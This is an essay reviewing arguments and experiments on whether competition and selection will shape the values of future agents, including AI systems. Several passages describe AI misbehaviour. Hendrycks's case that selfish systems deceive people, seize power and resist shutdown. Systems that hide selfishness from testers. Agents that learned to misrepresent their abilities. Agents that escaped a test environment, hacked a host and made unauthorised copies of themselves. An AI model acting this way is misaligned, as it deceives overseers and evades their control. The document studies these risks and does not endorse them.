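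Crawford concedes that it is implausible for one fanatical group to keep a higher rate forever, but he finds it just as implausible that the aligned group would always beat every fanatical one. Fanatical movements have grown fastest in times of fear and uncertainty, when a simple story and a strong group identity appeal to people, and such growth may not last. In another version of the model, the aligned group starts at 5% of the population with a steady rate of 1.5, and ten fanatical groups start at 9.5% each. The fanatical groups take turns growing at a rate of 2, while the other nine have a rate of 0.8. One of them is always growing faster than the aligned group, but each averages only 0.92 over a full cycle. After each fanatical group has had one turn, the aligned group makes up more than 90% of the population.

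Crawford underestimates how long the aligned group takes to grow in his simplest case, which has no fanatics. He says that if the group starts at 1% and spreads 10% faster than everyone else, it will reach 5% within seven steps. To do so, the ratio of aligned people to others has to rise from 1/99 to 5/95, a factor of 5.21. With rates of 1.1 and 1, the equation gives t = ln(5.21)/0.1, or about 16.5 steps, and a little over 17 if the advantage compounds once per step. After seven steps the group would have only about 2%, and to reach 5% by then it would have to spread roughly 24% faster. The group still wins eventually, but the error matters over decades because a rival has more than twice as long to appear.

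The model can also track influence instead of numbers, by giving more weight to people with more power. It is unclear whether this change favours the aligned group or the fanatics. The aligned group may reason better and compromise more readily, while fanatics are more willing to seize power and silence opponents.

Crawford also doubts that people who care about the far future will influence it more than those who don't, even if nobody is a fanatic. Those who care hesitate to do anything drastic because they see more at stake, know how uncertain the consequences are, and are less sure that they would endorse their present values after more thought. Short-term thinkers hesitate less, and their actions can still have long-lasting effects. His example is Donald Trump's decision to withdraw the United States from the Paris climate agreement.

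The point about caution is good, but the example only partly supports it. Christiano's claim is about whose aims the future will serve. A politician who changes the climate for centuries to win an argument this year has affected the future without making it serve his aims. Short-term thinkers would weaken the claim more if they did something patient people couldn't later undo, such as setting up an entrenched dictatorship.

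### Stealing a rival's strategy

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano borrowed a name from game theory for the idea that good values can compete. Strategy-stealing is a proof that, in games where an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a strategy that guarantees a win. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy, and both would win, which is impossible.

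Christiano supposes that AI systems with aims of their own control 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. One might then hope that at least 99% of the universe's resources would go to things humans like. He credits Jessica Taylor with the argument for this. If the humans are divided into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI systems and the same ability to gain influence, then by symmetry all 100 parties should expect equal shares. Together, the humans should therefore expect 99%.

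*Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, a comment on the post, groups the exceptions. Taylor's argument requires one side's gain to equal the other's loss, but in practice a party can threaten to destroy something its rivals value more than it does, and they may give way. Some goals are also easier to pursue than others. An institution that maximises something easy to check, such as sales, is easier to build than one that pursues people's considered good, and people coordinate more easily around a simple goal. People with complicated values may also need living humans to decide how resources should eventually be used, and those humans are vulnerable.

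In another exchange about the post, Wei Dai worried that most people currently put too little weight on the long term, so AI systems that care about it more would start with a larger share of the influence over it. Christiano thought this might give them a one-time advantage without changing the basic dynamic, but Wei Dai answered that a one-time loss could still amount to much of the universe's potential value. Christiano shared part of the worry, since people might hand their resources to a badly designed system because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

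### Values that seek only growth

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took up the same question in a July 2025 talk, "Can Goodness Compete?", which separates several problems that people often treat as one. One is whether humans can compete as workers, and he thinks that in the long run they can't. Human values could still survive, because work can serve the values of someone other than the worker. When parents hire a security guard for their children, the protection reflects the parents' love, whatever the guard feels. Advanced AI could in principle do all the work on behalf of human values in the same way. Giving AI systems good aims may be hard, but Carlsmith sets that difficulty aside too, because he thinks a problem would remain even if someone solved it.

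He then distinguishes two ways competition itself can go wrong. In some contests, everyone ends up worse off than they could have been, as in an arms race where both sides would prefer smaller arsenals, or among Alexander's fish farmers, who would all vote for compulsory filters. Everyone in such a contest has a reason to agree on something better, so he is fairly optimistic that better technology for making and keeping agreements will help. In other contests, good values are at a disadvantage even though nobody is making a collective mistake. Carlsmith thinks *Meditations on Moloch* doesn't separate the two clearly enough.

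His hardest case of the second kind is an agent like Shulman's Locusts, which wants to grow and consume resources and has no further use for them. He compares it with an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. The paperclip maker would rather not burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner, because it could turn that galaxy into paperclips instead. It and the friends of happiness would both gain from an agreement to slow down. A locust would gain nothing from such an agreement, because it wants to burn the galaxy. It also likes building weapons, so nobody can negotiate an end to an arms race with it.

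Carlsmith lists other ways in which an agent with good values might fail to match its rivals:

- It may refuse to lie, cheat or steal, even when doing so would help it win.
- The winning strategy may itself involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny.
- It may have frail humans to protect.
- It may spend resources on keeping its values stable, while a rival doesn't care what its successors want.
- Its values may be less persuasive than a rival's.
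- It may stop to reflect while a less cautious rival goes ahead, even if the rival is making a mistake by its own standards.

Shulman's figure of a trillionth leaves out several of these disadvantages. The first two are a particular problem for copying a rival's strategy, because an altruist who copied everything would have given up some of what she was trying to protect.

Carlsmith admits that the test is unfair in one respect, because he can search all possible values for one that beats good values, and it would be surprising if there were none. A real contest might never include such a value. But he also sees a steady pressure towards locust-like values, because an agent that comes to want power for its own sake may gain an advantage over one that wants it only as a means. He therefore thinks the best futures would have to restrain competition, at least from agents like these, although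 the power to do so would itself be frightening.

One commenter thought Carlsmith overestimated the loss. Targets in space are far apart and take a lot of resources to reach, so whoever arrives first may be able to hold a star system against a much larger attacker with relatively few resources. The commenter put the probability that defence has the advantage at about 80%. If locusts do no harm in that case and ruin everything otherwise, ignoring them would lose about 20% of the future's expected value. That is still an enormous loss, but far smaller than the near-total one the locust scenario suggests. However, defence protects only what someone already holds, so the reply also depends on Shulman's argument that locusts would not reach the unclaimed stars much sooner. The commenter also acknowledged that the most efficient structures in space might be easy targets, and that some weapon might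 destroy everything without capturing anything.

A locust world might also have some value. Its inhabitants would have to build spaceships, solve new problems and probably keep becoming more intelligent. If any mind that can model itself and the world is conscious, there would be plenty of consciousness. Carlsmith is less hopeful about pleasure, and doubts that cooperation among the strong would extend to kindness towards the weak. He thinks such a world could plausibly be terrible, so nobody should simply let it happen.

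### Descendants who want descendants

Hanson expects that with enough further evolution, our descendants, whether biological or artificial, will "simply value more descendants", even if no one designs them to. He asked whether our descendants would want what we want in *Evolved Preferences* (1997) and gave this answer in *On Evolved Values* (2021). Bostrom had already suggested that people might evolve a direct desire for offspring. Hanson argues that in varied and changing environments, an agent should do better if it knows its aim and can work out how to achieve it than if it relies on a mess of habits and desires.

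Hanson thinks social rules would not prevent this. If mobs punish people who break norms, selection favours those who please the mob in order to reproduce. If a world government decides who may reproduce, selection favours those who win influence over it. If an altruist builds a useful bridge in a way that reduces her own long-term reproduction, including the spread of the habits that led her to build it, fewer people in the future will be inclined to build bridges. Hanson asks whether civilisation is better off with more such acts today and fewer later. He sees no alternative except to stop or drastically slow evolution, and he thinks the risk of stagnation is too great to justify that.

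Hanson and Christiano both think that capable agents will plan, and that those who neglect the future will lose influence over it. They disagree about whether selection favours only agents who want descendants for their own sake, or also those who want them as a means to something else. A patient altruist who postpones every good deed behaves just like an agent who wants descendants for their own sake, until she starts spending her resources on good deeds. If she waits until competition has ended, selection will have had no chance to remove her. Hanson's prediction looks more plausible if competition never ends, or if she spends a little along the way. His prediction also requires values to vary from one generation to the next, which copying with error correction might largely prevent.

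A reader of Hanson's later post *More On Evolved Values* pointed out that wanting descendants is a less definite aim than it sounds, because an agent has to decide what counts as its descendant. Few people would be pleased to have a million children who were mindless frogs. If an agent counts only beings that share its concern for happiness, then wanting many descendants goes together with wanting a happy future. Hanson had noted that there may be several stable outcomes, and that in some of them maximising reproduction also serves other values, but he thought the conditions for those outcomes would be hard to maintain.

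In the later post, Hanson partly changed his mind. He compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, whose job is to make a good impression, not to make decisions. Some part of an agent may benefit from knowing that the agent only wants descendants, but it would be foolish to tell possible allies this. People declare values partly to show which groups they support, and treating something as sacred is a good way to do that. He therefore expects evolved agents to express values closer to present human ones than he had thought. He expects the gap between declared and real values to shrink only under scrutiny, so how reassuring this is depends on how closely others can watch what an agent does.

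### How much altruism would be left

In *The Future of Darwinism* (2013), Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, agrees with Christiano that altruists who plan for the far future might fight hard enough for power to avoid dying out. But he thinks much of today's altruism comes from emotions that are by-products of evolution, and that competition may eliminate these emotions. He expects pure altruism to remain a minority value because many other capable planners, such as corporations and states, have different goals.

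He also doubts that extreme patience gives much advantage. A long-term investor may well beat a reckless one, but a company that plans ruthlessly for the next twenty years already has strong influence over governments. He can't see how caring about the year 1,000,000 would help anyone displace it. Altruists might try to shape advanced AI early, but rich egoists will invest in the same companies, and the US military is interested too.

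Selfish people can also be patient. People who expect to live for billions of years, or expect their children to, have a selfish reason to care about the distant future. Christiano partly allows for this, saying that preferences about oneself will die off only "for a narrow conception of personal identity". But a billionaire who expects to live forever has much the same reason to save as a patient altruist, and the argument gives no reason to expect the altruist to outcompete the billionaire.

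Tomasik distrusts theoretical arguments for dramatic change because equally convincing arguments for the opposite conclusion are often easy to construct. His starting guess is that the balance of egoism and altruism in the far future will resemble the balance among powerful people today, some of whom are fairly generous, while many are mildly altruistic but mostly serve themselves. He expects the strong to keep cooperating with each other because they benefit from it, but is unsure whether compassion for the powerless will continue. If he is right, the protection of animals and other beings with nothing to offer in return would depend on how much a generous minority could offer the majority in exchange for it, and on whether the majority would accept.

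## Whether selection among AI systems would favour selfish ones

Tomasik takes today's powerful people as his guide to the far future, but the most powerful agents may not be people. In the 2023 paper that predicts success for selfish and deceptive AI systems, Hendrycks argues that selection could shape these systems whatever their designers intend. The argument has three premises:

1. AI systems vary, newer ones resemble older ones, and some spread faster than others.
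2. Competition between firms and between armies weakens people's other controls over which systems survive, so selection may become the dominant force in AI development.
3. Selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, except in conditions that are unlikely to hold between AI systems and humans.

Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

The first premise, which applies Lewontin's conditions to AI, is the easiest to accept. Companies, armies and individuals want systems for different jobs. Developers modify old systems, reuse their training data and imitate successful competitors. Users adopt some systems and abandon others. Generations could also be very short. If each lasted a day, a change that would take 11,500 years in humans would take about fifteen months.

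For the second premise, Hendrycks relies on the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that its engineers could inspect. AlphaZero later learned chess by playing against itself, and language models developed abilities that their developers hadn't foreseen. At each step, performance improved but developers understood their systems less. Hendrycks expects human oversight to decline too, because a firm that checks every decision will be slower than one that doesn't. Firms may also loosen the rules they give their systems. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told never to break it.

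This history shows that developers will give up transparency for better performance, but not that they will accept selfish systems, since a system can be hard to understand without being selfish.

### What "selfish" means

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps an agent's own information to spread, often at the expense of others. For an animal this information is its genes, and for an AI system it could be its code or design. An agent can be selfish in this sense without intending to be. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite of cattle, has no idea what it is doing when it makes an ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat the ant. Similarly, an AI system might spread because it tells users what they want to hear, or because a company's operations depend on it so heavily that nobody wants to switch it off.

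Hendrycks even says that an AI system that takes over a person's job is often behaving selfishly. A definition this broad makes the third premise easier to accept but the conclusion less alarming, because a dishwasher that replaces kitchen staff might count as selfish too. To predict the frightening behaviours, which are deceiving people, seizing power and resisting shutdown, Hendrycks has to show that they would help a system to spread. That depends on who decides which systems spread.

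### Why cooperation might leave humans out

Hendrycks accepts that selection can produce cooperation, but expects AI systems to cooperate with each other more than with us. Once AI systems no longer needed us, neither reciprocity nor competition between groups would protect humans, and kin selection would favour other AI systems, since we are more closely related to cows than to any AI. (Hendrycks states Hamilton's rule the wrong way round, but this doesn't affect the point.)

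Another hope is that more intelligent systems will be more moral. Hendrycks points out that this would protect us only if moral truths exist and reason can discover them, if acting on them is good for humans, and if AI systems choose to act on them. Even if each condition were 80% likely given the ones before it, the probability of all three would be only 51%. The second condition is doubtful under some well-known moral theories. For example, a powerful AI system that wanted to maximise total pleasure might replace humans with beings that produced more pleasure from the same resources.

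These arguments give good reasons not to expect kindness towards humans to evolve by itself, but people could select for it deliberately, as they have in dogs.

### Breeding and blind selection

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They use Godfrey-Smith's framework, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. These include how accurately individuals are copied, whether small changes usually make only small differences to fitness, and how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck.

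AI development differs from standard biological evolution in several ways. Companies borrow features from competitors, so one system can inherit from several lineages. Engineers can make large, planned changes. Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is that intelligent agents choose which variants to keep. Dog breeders did the same, and they often killed aggressive animals or stopped them from breeding. Although the dogs varied, passed on their traits and reproduced at different rates, many breeds became docile.

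Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of "natural selection". The broad meaning, which includes breeding, makes it easy to show that selection will act on AI. But Hendrycks's prediction that AI systems will be selfish is based on what blind selection has done in the wild. This criticism seems right, so the third premise needs a further argument about what the selectors will want.

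Human control over selection would not guarantee safe AI systems. People have bred dogs to fight, and Boudry and Friederich say that a military AI designed to kill would count as domesticated if humans fully controlled its reproduction.

An AI system that understood how people were selecting it might also pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich reply that only a system that was already selfish would have a reason to pretend, so deception can't explain how selfishness first evolved. But selfishness could begin in another way, such as by accident in training. If testers then removed every system whose selfishness they noticed, the selfish systems that remained would be the ones that hid it best.

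### What buyers reward

In a market, customers do much of the selection. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying has become much safer even though airlines compete fiercely, because passengers care about safety and governments regulate it. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI will be harder to regulate than aircraft or nuclear reactors, because it has many uses and engineers understand little of how it works.

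Aviation is a favourable case because passengers want to survive and everyone notices a crash. Buyers of AI may want something that harms other people, or may be unable to tell whether they got what they paid for.

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two biologists and an AI researcher, distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They doubt that comparing AI development to breeding is reassuring. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, quotes their objection that even if AI companies select for docility, the platforms that use their systems may select for engagement or the ability to evade filters. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, and compares it to tobacco companies making cigarettes addictive. He also thinks that having many breeders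 with different aims makes it less likely that all AI systems will become selfish, just as dog breeders with different aims have produced very different dogs.

The cigarette comparison preserves the distinction between breeding and blind selection but makes it much less reassuring. Premise 2 of the case for acceptance is that selection tends to favour what humans value, and it matters little to that premise whether blind competition or a marketing department made a product harmful.

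Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, so tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. If a system fails once in a million tasks, a test of 100,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong, yet a billion uses would produce about a thousand failures. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders also judged by outward traits, without knowing any genetics. That is true, but a popular AI system may run as millions of copies with the same hidden fault, whereas a dog with a hidden fault is one dangerous animal.

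### A market that bred bad calculators

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested what happens when a market doesn't pay for what people want. In each run, twenty agents answered an arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. All of them used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. An agent started with 1,000 units of money, earned 100 for any answer and went bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The experimenters replaced each bankrupt agent with one whose prompt was a rewritten version of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

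One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. The other had no fine for mistakes but charged 1 unit for every token of output (a word or part of a word). At the start, agents answered 37% of the problems correctly and used about 310 tokens per answer, so the average agent lost roughly 210 units a round in either market.

By the last round, accuracy had risen to 94% in the market that fined mistakes. In the market that charged for tokens, it had fallen to 10%, and agents used only 160 tokens. Their prompts contained instructions such as "Silence is mandatory". In eight of this market's ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder.

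None of the agents knew how the market paid them, so they couldn't have been scheming. They became inaccurate because the model needs tokens to work through a calculation. Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a control without payments, removing two agents at random each round. Accuracy in the control rose to 67%, but the increase wasn't statistically significant. Some of the improvement in the first market may therefore come from how the model rewrites prompts, but this can't explain the collapse in accuracy in the second.

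Nobody selected for wrong answers. They arose because the market charged for one trait and ignored another that was linked to it. Boudry and Friederich could point out that a different payment rule produced accurate agents, but real buyers might easily ignore the linked trait too when answers are expensive to check.

Competition can also reward deception directly. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Zonghao Ying and others, in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions. The agents learned to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. Individual agents learned this behaviour rather than being selected for it, but a market that copied the winners would spread the deception.

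### Whether cooperation survives selection

Early experiments on cooperation gave mixed results. In 2024 Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had language models play a repeated donor game for ten generations, with the top half of the agents surviving each time. Cooperation increased among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but decreased among those based on GPT-4o, both of which are now old models.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, tested four newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each model wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma in response to three styles of prompt. In each round, two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator earns 5 while the cooperator earns nothing. Populations of twelve agents then evolved until one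 of the three attitudes had taken over. Zúñiga Bolívar ran this 500 times for each combination of model and prompt style, under four conditions. In two of them, each move had a 10% chance of being reversed.

| Aggressive agents at the start | Chance of a mistaken move | Aggressive takeovers if selection had no effect | Aggressive takeovers observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 | None | 33% | 2% to 27% |
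| 4 of 12 | 10% | 33% | 14% to 40% |
| 8 of 12 | None | 67% | 12% to 65% |
| 8 of 12 | 10% | 67% | 52% to 77% |

Without mistakes, selection worked against aggression in every combination, even when most agents were aggressive at the start, because cooperators retaliated. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and its basic prompt, for example, aggressive agents earned about 1.9 a round against cooperators, while two cooperators earned almost 3 each. Mistakes made cooperation more fragile, but even with mistakes and an aggressive majority, aggression exceeded the 67% baseline in only three of the twelve combinations, all of them with Google's models.

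When each of the four models criticised and rewrote its strategies, the earnings of aggressive agents rose relative to those of cooperative ones. Better reasoning may therefore reduce the advantage of cooperating.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who could choose one of three recent models and tell it to act selfishly or for the collective good. The assistants played in groups of 4 or 64, and users tended to copy the choices of others who earned more. Cooperation did much worse in the larger groups, where selfish assistants came to dominate and total earnings were low.

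One of the games shows why group size matters. Each player can keep 1 unit or put it into a pot, which doubles and is then shared equally. If everyone contributes, each player gets 2 instead of 1. But a contributor gets back only 0.5 of their own unit in a group of 4, and about 0.03 in a group of 64. Players see how many others contributed but not who, so they can't punish a particular free-rider.

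These results weaken Boudry's argument that many breeders with different aims are unlikely to produce one selfish type. The users began with different preferences, but by copying what succeeded they moved towards the same choice and ended up worse off. The fish farmers faced the same problem with their filters.

Neither experiment tests the hardest case Hendrycks worries about, in which AI systems no longer need humans. The agents in both experiments had similar power and could all gain from cooperating. The experiments show which attitudes spread after a prompt has introduced them, but they don't test whether selfishness would arise without a prompt.

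### When the rules change too

Regulation could change what is profitable, as a law would for the fish farmers. But AI development also affects regulation, and *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) proposes studying how the two shape each other. Firms, governments and users respond to one another's decisions, which could lead to a race or to cooperation on safety. Because developers can modify AI and deploy it widely so quickly, a small change in the rules might have large effects that depend on what has happened before. The paper leaves the question of which rules would steer this process towards safety to future research.

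In some simple models, a few agents that always cooperate are enough to stabilise cooperation among everyone else. This depends on how strong selection is, but it suggests that regulators might be able to change how most AI systems behave without controlling all of them.

### Systems that reproduce without supervision

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AI systems copied themselves without human supervision and competed for money and computing power over many generations, they would probably come to seek dominance and resist being switched off. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral", as domestic animals do when they escape and breed on their own.

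People disagree about how close this is. Müller and colleagues think some current methods are moving towards it, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents produce modified versions of themselves. Boudry replies that humans still chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents reproduce. In their July 2026 reply, Müller and colleagues say that AI systems have already copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and have also made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. A reader of Boudry's later essay pointed to an incident in which agents running on OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Escaping and copying remove some of the obstacles to evolution, but evolution also requires the copies to vary and keep competing.

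Feral systems would be hard to eliminate, since any incomplete attempt would favour those best at evading it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this but expects a long arms race rather than a catastrophe, because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and computer viruses have never destroyed the world's computers. He mentions one worrying exception, which is that humans drove large animals to extinction in the late Pleistocene. He thinks feral AI would be different because it would have to compete with domesticated AI. This would protect us only if the domesticated systems were capable enough and stayed on our side.

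Another reader pointed out that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, so feral AI might keep much of its docility at first. Selection could wear this docility away over many generations, but people might have time to respond before then.

Boudry supports Müller and colleagues' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents. Regulators would also need to recognise when a system had become able to evolve. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that the distinction between breeding and an open ecosystem will be hard to apply until someone defines measurable thresholds for it.

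## Whether selection has to decide the future

A ban on self-replicating AI agents would stop one process of selection before it started. If people could stop selection on a much larger scale, premise 1 of the case for acceptance would be false, because selection would no longer largely decide what the long-run future contains.

### Futures that nobody chooses

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls a future evolutionary if competition makes it significantly and lastingly different from the one the most powerful actors would have chosen if they could have deliberately steered events beforehand. A compromise that leaves everybody somewhat dissatisfied still counts as chosen, and so does a world full of elections and competing shops, as long as people set up that competition on purpose. The definition is neutral about value, so an evolutionary future could turn out well. Value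 erosion, a term Assadi credits to Allan Dafoe, covers only the cases in which competition permanently removes much of what could have been good.

Assadi's historical example is the spread of farming. Farming produces more food from a given area than hunting and gathering, so farming societies could support more people and tended to win when population growth led to fights over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, until nearly everyone farmed. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they displaced. The writer Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that nobody chose farming, so it wasn't really a mistake.

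Farming also shows why the definition should be neutral. It made possible the wealth and long lives that many people now have, but hundreds of generations died before those benefits arrived.

Modern life seems to leave more room for choice. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer, and this probably harms their economies. Constitutions and religions can keep features that give no obvious advantage for centuries. Assadi suspects that this freedom is temporary, partly because technology is changing too fast for selection to keep up. A custom with a 1% annual advantage takes about 460 years to spread from 1% of societies to half of them, which is longer than the industrial era has lasted. If technology eventually stops changing, the same customs could stay advantageous long enough to take over.

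Competition could also affect the future permanently even if it were temporary, because whoever chose the future afterwards would have values that competition had already altered.

### What could prevent an evolutionary future

Assadi identifies three conditions that could each prevent such a future: a world government, strong coordination between separate powers, and a strong advantage for defenders.

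A world government could ban practices that give their users an advantage but that hardly anyone wants to see spread. It is hard to tell from the long-run trend whether one will form and last. Political units have grown from bands to cities to empires and superpowers, which suggests that one state might eventually rule everyone. But no state ever has, and even one that ruled for a million years before breaking up would have lasted for only a tiny fraction of the time Earth will remain habitable.

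Countries might hand over their power voluntarily, or one might conquer the rest after a burst of economic growth. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%. Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration might take China or the United States from about 15% to, say, 95%. That seems too high, because the ratio of Britain's output to everyone else's rose about 17-fold, and the same rise from 15% would give a share of about 76%. Wealth also might not be enough for conquest. North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output, but its nuclear weapons and artillery give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence.

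Separate powers could instead agree on limits and enforce them among themselves. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered places and drew lots for them. Each fisher then moved along one place a day, and the fishers enforced the rules themselves. Their problem was much like that of Alexander's fish farmers, but they solved it without an outside authority. Countries have limited CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, in a similar way.

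Agreement is harder between rivals who distrust each other. Suppose two countries accept that one would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could avoid fighting by giving that country 60% of the disputed land. But the land would make it stronger, and nothing would stop it from demanding more next year. One proposed solution is for each side to deposit a large sum that it loses if it breaks the agreement. Another is to build "treaty bots", robots that enforce the agreement automatically.

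But a rival might sabotage the design of such a robot. In 2015, entrants in a programming contest had to write software that looked honest but cheated in a fictional disarmament inspection. The winning program accepted objects with very little fissile material as nuclear weapons, so a country could have got credit for dismantling weapons it still had.

If defence were much easier than attack, agreement would be unnecessary, because people could live as they liked without rivals taking over. The hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean, faced no competition from farmers until ships could reach them, and some still live by hunting and gathering. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will carry groups of galaxies so far apart that they can no longer affect each other. It is unclear whether technology will favour attackers or defenders before then. People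 who hoped to rely on a defensive advantage might also have to compete hard until they had one, as Shulman's Eudaimonians do.

### A lower bound on the probability

If an evolutionary future is certain whenever all three barriers are missing, its probability must be at least the probability that all three are missing:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

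Assadi does not defend particular numbers. As an illustration, if the figures were 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, then 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21, so anyone who accepted them should put the probability of an evolutionary future at 21% or more. This assumes that humanity doesn't go extinct or lose control to AI first. If there were a 10% chance of either happening, the result would be 0.21 × 0.9, or about 19%.

The result is only a minimum because a barrier can exist without restraining competition. A world government, for instance, might let competition continue. The word "given" in the formula matters because the barriers may be related. If countries have failed to form a world government because they distrust each other, they are also less likely to coordinate in other ways, so multiplying three separate guesses would tend to give too low an answer. However, unrestrained competition might happen to produce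 a future that people wanted anyway. A one-in-five chance of that would reduce the 21% to about 17%.

Moderate confidence in all three barriers would be enough to dismiss the possibility, although Assadi argues that this would take very confident beliefs about the future. A person who gave each barrier an 80% chance of holding, assuming the others had failed, would put the chance of all three failing at 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, which is less than 1%. But 80% is a high estimate for a world government, since there has never been one.

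The formula gives even less support to the view that selection is bound to win. With the illustrative figures, there is a 79% chance that at least one barrier will exist, which would give somebody the opportunity to choose.

### Changing what selection rewards

If competition would otherwise lead to one of Bostrom's two bleak futures, in which minds lose consciousness or do nothing but work, he sees only two remedies. People could prevent the dangerous types of agent from arising, or they could change what selection rewards so that eudaemonic agents, who stay conscious and do some things for their own sake, can thrive.

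Preventing copying errors looks fairly easy for software. An upload could check each copy against the original before running it, and engineers could encrypt a self-replicating machine's instructions so that almost any random change would break it. But new types can also arise as people grow up, learn and acquire new abilities, and combining modules from different minds could have effects nobody predicted. Preventing every dangerous change might require a static society in which nobody was allowed to experiment, which Bostrom thinks undesirable in itself.

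Prevention would also come too late, because some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead. Bostrom sees no way to remove them from the population that is both practical and ethical. He would therefore use prevention only as a supplement, for example in laws against building powerful AI with goals hostile to human values.

Laws, institutions and other people's attitudes already affect who succeeds, so changing what selection rewards would not be entirely new. Bostrom thinks it would be misleading to describe his proposal as helping the unfit, because fitness depends partly on how a society is arranged. Other kinds of agent would not have to disappear, and many would be useful, as other species are to humans.

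Bostrom's example is the outsourcing of mental work to unconscious modules. Banning it would waste resources, because outsourcing is often the most efficient way to do a job. He prefers to tax it and subsidise eudaemonic minds, so that people outsource only where they gain most. Such a transfer could equalise growth between the two groups whose wealth grew by 10% and 9% a year. If they start out equally rich, an annual tax of 0.5% on the faster group's wealth, paid to the slower group, makes both grow by 9.5%, and the slower group keeps its half of the total.

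People who value eudaemonic life could pay for it themselves, but Bostrom doubts that this would be enough. Powerful rivals might rob them or get laws passed in their own favour. Their values, or those of their children, might gradually change. They would also face the fish farmers' problem, since each of them might leave the others to pay.

The tax would have to cover everyone. Suppose a second country starts out equally rich, has no such tax and grows by the full 10%. After five centuries it is nearly ten times as rich as the country with the tax. Selection would then act on countries instead of individuals, and Bostrom expects it to marginalise the country with the tax, destroy it or force it to change its policy. A country that foresaw this might give up the policy much sooner. He concludes that only a singleton, which would have no outside competitors, could control evolution.

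A singleton would not have to be a dictatorship. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world government, a stable alliance of leading powers, a superintelligent machine and a widely shared moral code that people enforce on one another. A singleton could leave people mostly alone and intervene only when something threatened its basic rules. To keep control as it expanded into space, it might send out only settlers who had a built-in desire to obey those rules and who would have to give their descendants the same desire.

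Assadi's third barrier suggests that "only a singleton" is too strong. If defence were easy enough, a country could keep its tax and become relatively poorer without losing its independence. But its rivals would still claim most of what nobody owned yet, such as distant stars.

### Whether AI could fix values in place

A singleton would have to last, and no human institution has lasted long enough to offer much precedent. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill says he thinks advanced AI could change this. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably for a while but always settles in one slot. Like Christiano, he expects technology to let people pass on their values reliably, and he thinks it could also protect rulers from death, rivals and unexpected inventions.

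A dominant power that wanted to keep a constitution in force forever could train an AI to understand and enforce it, put the AI in charge of the police and the army, and store copies in many places. Because the working system would change as it learned, the power would also keep the original and reload it to check that later versions had the same aims. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way, if each could verify the other's AI systems. Rulers might also live indefinitely as software, and they might design citizens who would never want to rebel.

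This is lock-in, though a locked-in world can still change. MacAskill uses a definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature is locked in once its long-run outcome has become much less uncertain. He expects the variance in how good the future might be to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking control.

A regime could make itself permanent in stages. If it is secure for ten years, it can use that time to become secure for another twenty, and then for another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It leads to permanent control only if the risk of failure shrinks fast enough from one period to the next. With a constant 95% chance of surviving each period, a regime would have a 60% chance of lasting ten periods, or about 10,000 years, but only a 36% chance of lasting twenty, or about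 10 million years.

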